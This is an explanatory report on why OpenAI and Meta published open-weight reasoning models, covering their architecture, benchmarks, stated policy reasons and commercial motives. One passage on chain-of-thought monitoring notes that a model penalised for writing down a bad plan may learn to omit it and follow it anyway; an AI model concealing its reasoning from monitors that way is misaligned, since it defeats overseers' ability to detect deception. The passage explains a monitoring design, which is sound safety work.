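# Why closed AI developers publish open-weight reasoning models

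## What was released and what open weights are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's abilities depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, answers questions the way its developer wants. Training is slow and expensive, but the resulting weights are stored in a file that the developer can either keep on its own servers or let anyone copy.

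Most of the leading American developers keep their models' weights private. Outsiders can use such a closed model only through the developer's service or a licensed host, often through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that someone else runs. The developer charges by the token, can watch for misuse, and can replace or withdraw the model. It also receives whatever the customer sends, and may store it unless their contract provides for zero data retention, which means the developer keeps neither requests nor answers.

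An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can run the model on machines their own organisation controls (local deployment). They can also train it further on chosen examples or tasks (fine-tuning). Many users do neither and pay an outside company to run the model for them (third-party hosting), so their requests go to someone else's servers, as they would with a closed model. Developers cannot withdraw the weights after publishing them. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can neither add safeguards to copies already in circulation nor "revoke access" to them.

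In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two large language models, its first such release since 2019. A year later Meta, which had moved its newest models behind closed access, published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer. Both companies sell access to closed models, so each was giving away some version of its own product. The quality of that version, as measured by specifications and test scores, differs from one release to the next.

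### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" comes from ordinary software, where programmers need the source code to study and change a program. A model's weights are a poor equivalent because they let a user run and alter the model but reveal little about how the developer made it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, which some free-software advocates thought too lenient.

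Neither company's release meets even that standard, because nobody could rebuild the models from the companies' descriptions of their training data. OpenAI describes the data for its two models as "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for Glimmer, lists publicly available data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products and services.

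Some writers call open-weight models "open-source" even when they don't meet the definition. OpenAI uses "open-weight" in its model card for GPT OSS, while Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, called the same release "open-source" in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Journalists also differed over Muse Glimmer. SiliconANGLE called it open-source without qualification, but Dent (2026) put the phrase in quotation marks in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

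Part of the confusion comes from the licence. Both gpt-oss models and Muse Glimmer carry Apache 2.0, which the Open Source Initiative recognises as an open-source licence for software. It lets anyone use, modify and sell the licensed work as long as they keep its notices. (OpenAI adds its own usage policy.) So the weights are released under open-source terms, even though the process that produced them stays private. Anyone could request the weights of Meta's earlier Llama models, but the licence was more restrictive and required a company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean Apache 2.0 license" as a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old".

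How much this matters depends on the use. The weights and the permissive licence are enough for a company that wants to keep its documents on its own premises. But a researcher who suspects that a model scored well on a test because it was trained on the questions needs the training data to check, and that data wasn't released.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It then published increasingly large versions, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers, whose count measures a model's size). GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was available only through an API. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size as well as its weights. Between 2019 and 2025 the company published no language model weights, though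 it did publish weights for other kinds of system, such as its speech recogniser Whisper.

Other developers, including Meta with Llama, filled that gap. The discussion changed on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, which means its developers trained it to work through intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models since the previous autumn but hid the full chain of thought from users. Anybody could read R1's intermediate steps and run the model.

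On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would publish an open-weight language model with reasoning ability in the coming months. In June, Altman moved the release to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. In July, the company postponed it again to run more safety tests and gave no new date. The tests included what OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, in which its staff fine-tuned the model to be harmful so they could estimate the most harm an outsider could do with it. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5.

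### The gpt-oss models

The main specifications, from OpenAI's model card, are these:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128, of which 4 run | 32, of which 4 run |
| File size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Hardware | one 80 GB GPU | about 16 GB of memory |

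The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture-of-experts. A conventional, dense model uses nearly all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token, and only the top four run. By OpenAI's count, the larger model has 114.7 billion parameters in its expert blocks, so four of the 128 experts account for about 3.6 billion. The attention layers, which process every token, add almost 1 billion, and the output layer adds another 0.6 billion, for the total of 5.1 billion active parameters shown in the table.

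The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model determines how much memory a machine needs to run it, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and so all of them must be loaded. The active parameter count determines how much calculation each token takes, and therefore much of the model's speed, which is why these models are fast for their size.

OpenAI made the models smaller by storing weights in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight. At that precision the larger model would take up about 234 GB, too much for a single 80 GB GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). OpenAI stored the expert weights in a format called MXFP4, which averages 4.25 bits per weight because each weight takes four bits and each block of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. It applied the compression during the later stages of training,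 so the published scores are for the compressed model that people download. An 80 GB GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, is still data-centre equipment, and only the smaller model runs on an ordinary laptop.

Both models read and write only text and can take in about 131,000 tokens at once. OpenAI trained them to search the web, run Python code and call other software, and a user can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, the larger model solved 50.4% of problems at low effort and 92.5% at high effort, without tools. The smaller one went from 37.1% to 91.7%, though OpenAI reports that it used more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average AIME problem. Extra reasoning helps less with recall. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model still trailed the larger one at high effort, 71.5%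 to 80.1%.

OpenAI compared the pair with three closed reasoning models that it was then selling: o3 and the smaller, cheaper o3-mini and o4-mini. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the pair, beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini. On a multiple-choice test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, against 80.7% for o3-mini, 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3, but it scored lower than o3-mini in Swahili and Yoruba. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic medical conversations, it nearly matched o3.

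Outside measurements agreed with OpenAI's tests of its own models. *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis the day after the release, also placed the larger model above o3-mini and below o4-mini. On the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 58 and gpt-oss-20b scored 48. The larger model was therefore the strongest American open-weight model, but it ranked behind Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, at 64, and an updated DeepSeek R1, at 59, whose file was more than ten times as large as gpt-oss-120b's. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a different composite and gives gpt-oss-120b 139.6 and GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the closed models OpenAI launched two days later, 139.8. That gap is well within the margin of error, which is several points either way.

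"Near-frontier" means close to the best available models but below them. The label is fair for gpt-oss-120b compared with the small commercial models of summer 2025, but generous compared with o3 or the full GPT-5.

It no longer fits at all. On a 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, gpt-oss-120b scored 12 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 51, according to the firm's *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*. On the fifth version of the index, introduced in late October 2026, gpt-oss-120b scores 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b*. The firm puts it in the lowest group of open-weight models with 40 to 150 billion parameters, though the median for that class is also only 4. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scores 20. The firm changed the tests each time and the model's weights are the same as in 2025, so the fall from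 58 to 12 to 4 does not show that the model got worse, but newer models have moved further ahead of it.

OpenAI appears not to have published a general successor to the two original gpt-oss models. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, but these were fine-tuned versions of the originals. The release index on OpenAI's website lists nine items from 9 July to 4 November 2026, including GPT-5.6 and several members of the GPT-6 family, and none of them is an open-weight model. In August 2026 OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b as one of the models for measuring the speed of its own chip, in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

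### Meta's Muse models

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights, through Llama. It then set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first product, Muse Spark, was closed. The article *Life After Llama* described this as a turn away from the open-weights strategy. It also noted that Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Raschka pointed out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Muse Spark was still available only through Meta's API in August 2026.

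Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes it as Meta's first open model in more than a year. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay on AI policy that ran to 6,500 words, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

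Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of another model, Muse Spark. It has 29.6 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. Unlike gpt-oss, it is dense, so each token takes several times as much calculation as in gpt-oss-120b, but the whole model needs far less memory. Uncompressed, it would take up about 55 GB. Meta offers two compressed versions at roughly four bits per weight, one for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory and one for cards with 32 GB, and estimates their average loss of accuracy at 1.0% and 0.2% respectively. Glimmer can therefore run on a high-end gaming card, while gpt-oss-120b needs a data-centre chip.

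To make up for the extra calculation, Meta supplies a small companion model that drafts blocks of 16 tokens for Glimmer to check. In Meta's measurements, this raised the speed from 75 to 233 tokens a second on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and from 24 to 38 on an Apple laptop with an M4 Max chip. Users can choose among four levels of reasoning but cannot turn reasoning off.

Meta's safety framework does not class Glimmer as "Frontier AI" because the model is generally weaker than Muse Spark. Meta compared Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and it beat both on about half of the two dozen benchmarks. It scored well above Qwen at calling outside software tools (75.5 against 62.5 on MCP Atlas) but well below it at operating a computer through its screen (65.9 against 75.6 on OSWorld-Verified).

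Comparing Glimmer with gpt-oss-120b also shows how much small models had improved in a year. Meta reports that Glimmer scores 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. OpenAI had reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, which has four times as many parameters. The two companies ran the test with different set-ups, so the size of the gap is approximate.

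Zuckerberg had written in August that another open release would come soon. On 15 October 2026, Meta published an open-weight version of Muse Spark itself, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This much larger mixture-of-experts model has 816 billion parameters in total, 42 billion of them active, and can take in a million tokens at once. Meta advertises that it can run at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. Together they can hold only a compressed copy, since at 16 bits per weight the model would need about 1.6 terabytes. Most users will presumably go through one of the hosting companies that offered it from the first day.

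Muse Spark Open has tighter terms than Glimmer, which uses Apache 2.0. Its Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that, in Meta's words, "allow many developers to use the model for free". That wording doesn't promise free use to every developer, so a company would have to read the licence before building on the model, as it did with Llama. Meta claims the top rank only among American models, which leaves Chinese models out of the comparison.

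## The developers' own case for release

OpenAI and Meta both explained their releases at length. The dates of their statements matter because a reason that a company gave only after it had decided to publish may not have motivated the decision. Some of their arguments support publishing a small or second-best model, while others, taken seriously, would support publishing the best one.

### OpenAI before the release

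Altman gave the earliest reason on record in a private email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. He proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and he wanted to do it before Stability AI, a start-up known for open-weight image models, or another rival did. He thought a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. OpenAI released no such model at the time, and it didn't repeat the argument in its 2025 launch documents.

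Altman made his best-known public remark on openness in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1. A user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman answered that the company was discussing it and that "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". In the rest of the reply, which Willison (2025) quotes, he said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority". The reply contains no argument for openness.

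Until then, OpenAI had cited China as a reason for staying closed, saying that Chinese firms would try to use its technology to improve their own models (Goldman, 2025, *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*). But by the end of March it was using China to argue for releasing open models. On 31 March, the day Altman announced the coming model, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote on LinkedIn that "democratic AI" led by the United States could prevail over "authoritarian AI" only through a balance of open and closed models. He argued that open models would put American tools in the hands of developers everywhere, while closed ones would carry the safeguards that protect America's lead and prevent misuse. In his announcement, Altman also looked forward to the model's use by large companies and governments that prefer to run a model themselves.

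Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". The two positions are compatible if more capable models are more dangerous, since a company can then release a weaker model and keep a stronger one closed. But the open model must be weak enough to release safely yet good enough that developers choose it over a free Chinese one.

### The reasons OpenAI gave at launch

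On 5 August 2025, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). A stack is the set of software layers on which developers build their products. OpenAI made a longer case the same day in a launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), and a policy post, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). The posts combine several arguments that are easier to judge separately.

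OpenAI argued that open models help poorer countries, small organisations and underfunded sectors that lack the budget or flexibility for proprietary models. It planned to offer gpt-oss to groups that its non-profit arm supports. This argument about access is much stronger for people who build things with models than for those who only want answers to questions. A university group or a small software firm can adapt a downloaded model to its own language or subject, pay no fee per token and know that OpenAI can't withdraw it. People who only want answers gain little, because ChatGPT already had a free tier.

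Another argument for release is that open-weight models can reach customers OpenAI couldn't otherwise serve. Some organisations can't use a closed model through an API, either because data-residency rules require them to keep certain data within a country or because they can't use an outside cloud service at all. Before the launch, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses such as running the models on an organisation's own premises and fine-tuning them on specialised data. Whether local use protects the data depends on the rest of the set-up.

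The research argument is that anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its full chain of thought, which they can't do with OpenAI's paid models. To keep this reasoning useful for monitoring, OpenAI didn't directly reward or penalise the model in training for what the intermediate steps contained. A person or program that checks the reasoning for signs of deception can catch only what the model writes down, and a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out and follow it anyway.

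In an example from the launch post, the instructions forbade gpt-oss-120b to use the number five in any form. The model used the word freely in its chain of thought while working out how to comply, then gave an answer that avoided it. Because unsupervised reasoning can contain false or harmful text, OpenAI advised developers not to show it directly to their users. Researchers could already read the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so OpenAI's release added another model to study and a statement of how the company had treated the reasoning in training.

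The policy post devotes the most space to the argument from national competition. The argument starts from a network effect, in which a tool becomes more useful as more people use it. Developers who adopt a model write software that connects to it, fine-tune it and make it run faster, which benefits other users. The most widely adopted models shape the standards that others follow, so the country that produces them gains what OpenAI calls "soft power". OpenAI uses the term "swing states" for countries that might build on either American or Chinese technology, and says that good open-weight models give them a reason to choose American technology. OpenAI offered the models to governments through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping allied states build AI infrastructure.

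OpenAI illustrates the network effect with Linux, the open-source operating system used on a large share of the world's servers. The example supports the claim about adoption better than the claim about influence, because Chinese companies run Linux as freely as American ones and no government controls it. The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss likewise lets a foreign developer retrain the model without any obligation to the United States. At the launch, Goldman noted, OpenAI declined to compare its models with Chinese open-weight models and said others could do so. The gpt-oss models ranked behind two of the Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. The national argument therefore depended on developers choosing gpt-oss for its ease of use and American origin.

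OpenAI's newsletter for readers in Washington, *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), also argued that open models produce economic benefits that their maker doesn't capture. It cited a Harvard study that valued all open-source software at nearly $9 trillion to its users. That figure covers decades of ordinary software, much of which users can inspect and rebuild, so it's at best a loose guide to the value of model weights.

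OpenAI also sells closed models, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on a call before the launch that the company viewed gpt-oss as "complementary to the other products that we release". The launch post recommends gpt-oss to developers who want to fine-tune a model and run it in their own environment, and the paid hosted models to those who want images, built-in tools and close integration with OpenAI's platform. OpenAI didn't offer gpt-oss through its own API or in ChatGPT, according to its help page.

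The best evidence for Brockman's view is VentureBeat's report from the same call that most of OpenAI's API customers were already combining its paid models with open models from other developers, though OpenAI wouldn't give a percentage. If so, an OpenAI open-weight model could replace a competitor's in work that OpenAI wouldn't have been paid for anyway. VentureBeat also expected the open-weight model to take some business from OpenAI's paid models.

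### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, thirteen days before the gpt-oss release. A short passage in the plan, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", makes much the same case for open models as OpenAI's posts (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can use them with data they can't send to an outside vendor, and academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The plan adds that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". It calls for "leading open models founded on American values".

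The plan's recommendations are modest. It calls for a better market for renting computing power, more computing power and data for researchers through a federal pilot programme, a new research strategy and efforts to get small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. None of these measures pays companies to publish weights, and the plan leaves the decision to release "fundamentally up to the developer".

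The passage still helped companies about to publish a model. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. The plan let American developers, who could previously be accused of helping a rival by publishing weights, present publication as serving national policy. OpenAI did so within two weeks, writing in its policy post that it had designed the models "to align with US policy priorities".

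The plan can't explain the decision, which Altman had announced almost four months earlier. The agreement between the two texts isn't independent support for either, because OpenAI had sent the White House advice for the plan in March. In that advice, OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and argued for both as a way to build AI "on American rails".

### Meta's return to open weights

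Zuckerberg once promised more than OpenAI ever did. In 2024, he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). He also expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, which would have meant publishing the best model available. He was more cautious in a July 2025 letter, where he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*. Meta cited safety again when it withheld the weights of Muse Spark in 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*.

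The company's public position had shifted again by the summer of 2026. On 24 July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Meta, OpenAI and many others. Much of it repeats the arguments of 2025, but it gives far more space to security. The signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses first. They also warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", which can be breached or fail without outsiders noticing. They concede that altered versions of a published model are hard to trace.

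Zuckerberg makes a broader argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with Muse Glimmer on 10 August. He argues that people want different things, so no single AI system can serve everyone's values, however well its developer trains it. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people with their own AI systems check one another, as institutions do in a democracy. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He says the same of cybersecurity, where a single superintelligent attacker could break into almost anything, but every system would become more secure if the ability were widely shared.

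The argument is strongest where the same ability serves attack and defence equally well. Zuckerberg treats biology more cautiously. He admits there are few precedents for judging the risk and proposes controls on physical materials. He also says that if harmful cases emerge "we should adjust our strategy", though doing so would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The essay also asks several things of the US government:

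- fewer restrictions on the data that American developers may use in training, because foreign developers face fewer
- protection for distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe"
- no limits on Americans' access to foreign open models
- continued export controls on advanced chips
- faster construction of power plants and data centres
- early government access to unfinished models, in place of a fixed review that could delay releases

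Several of these requests would help Meta whether or not it published any weights. The request about distillation is the most contentious. Meta needed nobody's permission to distil Glimmer from its own Muse Spark, so the principle matters for learning from other companies' models, which OpenAI had feared Chinese developers would do. The July letter also defends distillation, but distinguishes it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

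Open releases also had a practical advantage, because the administration had told developers earlier in August that it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited in Michael West Media's *Meta wants lower AI barriers as it launches new model*.

The essay directly explains Meta's change of course in only one sentence, which says that "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", the company will resume releasing some open models. This gives an organisational reason for the timing, since the new division built its main product first and turned to open releases afterwards. It doesn't explain why the balance of power had allowed Meta to keep Muse Spark closed a few months earlier. The essay also says that open models will make up a large share of global AI use and that America and its allies should lead in them. OpenAI had made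 a similar argument a year earlier, and Chinese open-weight models had improved a good deal between the two statements.

### Which reasons would also open the flagship

Most of the reasons that the companies gave aren't specific to small or second-best models.

| Reason | When the company gave it | Would it justify publishing the flagship? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed development is on the "wrong side of history" | January 2025, before OpenAI announced a release | Yes |
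| American models should set the standard | March 2025, as OpenAI announced the release | Yes, even more strongly |
| Some customers must run their own model | March 2025, in detail at launch | Yes, for those with the hardware |
| People who can't pay need access | August 2025, at launch | Partly, since larger models need costlier machines |
| Researchers need visible reasoning | August 2025, at launch | Yes |
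| Open models complement paid ones | August 2025, at launch | No |
| Defenders need strong models | July 2026, in the open letter | Yes |
| Power should be widely spread | 2024, and at length with Glimmer in August 2026 | Yes |

Some of these aims don't strictly require open weights. OpenAI, for example, could let researchers read its flagship's reasoning through the API, though they couldn't then retrain the model to see what changes. Meta could likewise spread the ability to use AI through a service it runs itself. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep "them for themselves", but his main remedy is a personal agent that Meta would run and offer free or cheaply to billions of people. Meta could still change or withdraw the model, leaving users with the kind of dependence he warns against.

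Meta says it holds models back for safety reasons. Under the arrangement Zuckerberg describes in his essay, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. With Muse Spark Open, Meta has come closer than OpenAI to publishing its main model. Zuckerberg doesn't say in the essay what happened to the safety concerns Meta cited when it first withheld Muse Spark.

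OpenAI also cites safety. Its launch post says that the results of malicious fine-tuning "informed our decision to release" gpt-oss, because even the altered model stayed below the level of dangerous ability that the company classes as High. A flagship model could fail the test that OpenAI used in 2025. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* placed the company's new model, Astra, at Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity, so OpenAI couldn't publish Astra's weights by that standard. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

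A second explanation came from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had helped draft the AI Action Plan while at the White House. On 17 July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its very large Kimi K3 model, Ball wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", as cloudmagazin (2026) reported. If a free model soon matches every leading one, a developer can't earn back the cost of the next training run, and investors stop funding progress. OpenAI still signed the open letter dated a week later. The two positions are compatible only if open models stay behind the frontier. The letter seems to favour that arrangement, since it recommends cheaper, specialised models for most work and "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

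Neither explanation covers every model that OpenAI keeps closed. GPT-5 nano scored almost exactly the same as gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, so it was neither at the frontier nor obviously more dangerous, yet OpenAI sold access to GPT-5 nano and gave gpt-oss-120b away. The company's only stated reason that explains this difference is Brockman's, that the open models complement the paid ones.

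## The commercial explanation

Brockman's remark is the closest OpenAI has come to giving a commercial reason for gpt-oss. Outside analysts have been blunter. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the release a "scorched earth policy", according to the newsletter Turing Post. In 每日经济新闻's *开源闭源之争实为商业利益博弈* (roughly, "The open-versus-closed dispute is really a contest of commercial interests", 2026), the Chinese commentator Du Hengfeng argued that every camp in the dispute over open weights was defending its own market. Packy McCormick, who writes about business strategy, said much the same with approval in Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, calling the signing of the July 2026 open letter "a selfish act" that happened to help consumers.

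There are several ways a free model could make its developer money, and some of them fit Meta or Nvidia better than OpenAI.

### Cheap models as a complement

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheaper printers, for example, raise demand for ink. McCormick quotes the software writer Joel Spolsky's lesson for technology companies: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditizing a product means making it so widely available that nobody can charge much for it.

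The commercial explanation accounts for most of the signatures on the open letter. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, Dell sells the machines and Microsoft builds models into its products, so all three gain when models are cheap. 每日经济新闻 adds cloud companies such as Amazon to this group, since they want more models to offer their customers. The explanation also fits Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising and would lose little if the price of models fell.

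The commercial explanation fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI sells models. Du and McCormick both count the company among the losers from cheap models. Du says that Moonshot, valued at $31.5 billion, cast doubt on OpenAI's valuation of more than $850 billion by building a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. Neither Du nor McCormick explains why OpenAI signed the letter anyway.

An open model can complement a paid one if the same customer uses both. A law firm might use OpenAI's gpt-oss to sort documents on its own machines and send the hard questions to a paid model. *OpenAI's Strategic Shift*, a United Nations University blog post, argues that such mixed use could widen OpenAI's influence even if its API revenue fell. But if the firm would otherwise have paid OpenAI to sort the documents too, the free model has replaced part of OpenAI's business. The effect depends on what each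 customer would have used if OpenAI had not released gpt-oss.

### Pushing down the price of mid-range models

Lambert thinks OpenAI gave away a model that undercut its own o4-mini and competitors' models of similar quality to drive paid models out of the lower end of the market before it launched GPT-5. OpenAI would then make its money from high-end models. This hurts a rival that sells only mid-range models more than it hurts OpenAI, because the rival has nothing better to sell to customers who are still willing to pay.

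On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, gpt-oss-120b cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to UNU's post. That was about a tenth of the $1.10 and $4.40 that OpenAI had been charging for o4-mini. But OpenAI was about to cut its own prices anyway. GPT-5 nano, which scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, went on sale two days later at $0.05 and $0.40. OpenAI therefore had little margin left to lose on its cheapest models.

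OpenAI's leaders had discussed using open releases against a rival before. One example is Altman's 2022 email to the board, which Willison reproduced. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes others from the same lawsuit. In a 2022 text message, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI. Mira Murati, then a senior executive, wanted OpenAI to set standards among developers and saw "reducing competition" as one long-term benefit. But she objected to rushing out a model just because Stability was about to release one.

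These messages are the best evidence of motive because the people who wrote them didn't expect to publish them. But they are three years older than gpt-oss, and Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI by the end of 2024. The competition had changed too. Altman had hoped that a free model would make it harder for new companies to raise money, which is a plausible threat to a start-up like Stability but a much weaker one to Alibaba, a large company that already had a stronger open model.

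Open-weight models have put pressure on prices since then. The investor Tunguz compared prices in July 2026 for work with nine input tokens to every output token. He found that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. Those figures reflect competition among many developers, most of them Chinese, and gpt-oss contributed little to them.

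### Keeping developers on OpenAI's formats

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a conversation format called harmony. The format labels each message by its source, such as the developer or the user, and puts the model's reasoning, its requests to other software and its final answer in separate channels. The labels match those in OpenAI's paid API. OpenAI warns in the model card that the models perform best only if developers use the format properly, so anyone who builds on gpt-oss has to learn OpenAI's conventions.

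Turing Post called this an "on-ramp" to the paid service. A developer who has written software for harmony, OpenAI's format, can switch to one of the company's stronger models with few changes. According to the newsletter, harmony could also lock developers in by becoming the default format for software agents, which would make leaving inconvenient.

Developers can also use the same conventions to move away from OpenAI. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, which hosts gpt-oss-120b, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that a developer could switch from OpenAI's API to Cerebras's in about 15 seconds without rewriting any code. OpenAI also published the harmony software under Apache 2.0, so competitors can make their own models compatible with it. A common format makes switching easy, which helps OpenAI only while it has the better or cheaper model.

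### Customers the API can't serve

*The Re-Opening of OpenAI* describes gpt-oss as a chance to win developers who prefer open models, whom OpenAI had left to Meta, Google and then the Chinese companies. OpenAI stressed at launch that some of these developers work for organisations that can't send their data to an outside service.

OpenAI earns nothing directly from its gpt-oss models. A bank that runs gpt-oss on its own servers owes no fee under the Apache 2.0 licence, and if it rents the model from a hosting company, that company gets the money. OpenAI profits only if the bank later buys something else, such as ChatGPT accounts for staff whose work is less sensitive. Organisations with the strictest rules on data have the best reason to adopt gpt-oss, but they are probably the least likely to buy a hosted product afterwards.

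### Recruiting and reputation

Openness can help a lab recruit, because researchers often like to work where outsiders can see and use what they make. Sutskever made this argument in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in response to Musk's lawsuit. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to advanced AI, but thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", as TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* reports. OpenAI was then a month old and had no product. By 2025 it was one of the best-known employers in the field, and gpt-oss revealed little of its research, so recruiting is unlikely to have mattered as much in the decision to release it.

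Reputation is a more convincing reason. Turing Post observed that OpenAI was not well liked among developers and had spent six months working on the release with Hugging Face, which developers did like. The models immediately topped Hugging Face's trending list. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss*, argued that DeepSeek had forced OpenAI to respond. He pointed out that gpt-oss copied R1's permissive licence, visible chain of thought and publication of some supporting tools. American companies had hidden their models' reasoning partly because rivals could train on it, but after R1 this made them look less open than a Chinese start-up.

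### The trade-off in numbers

All these mechanisms involve the same trade-off, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose that 100 customers adopt a company's open model. Without it, *a* of them would have stayed on the company's paid API, so the company loses a margin of *m* on each. The other *b* would have used a rival's open weights, so their switch costs the company nothing. Each of the *b* later buys a paid service with probability *q*, which earns the company a margin of *n*. If *K* is the cost of making and testing the open model, releasing it pays when

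*b* × *q* × *n* > *a* × *m* + *K*

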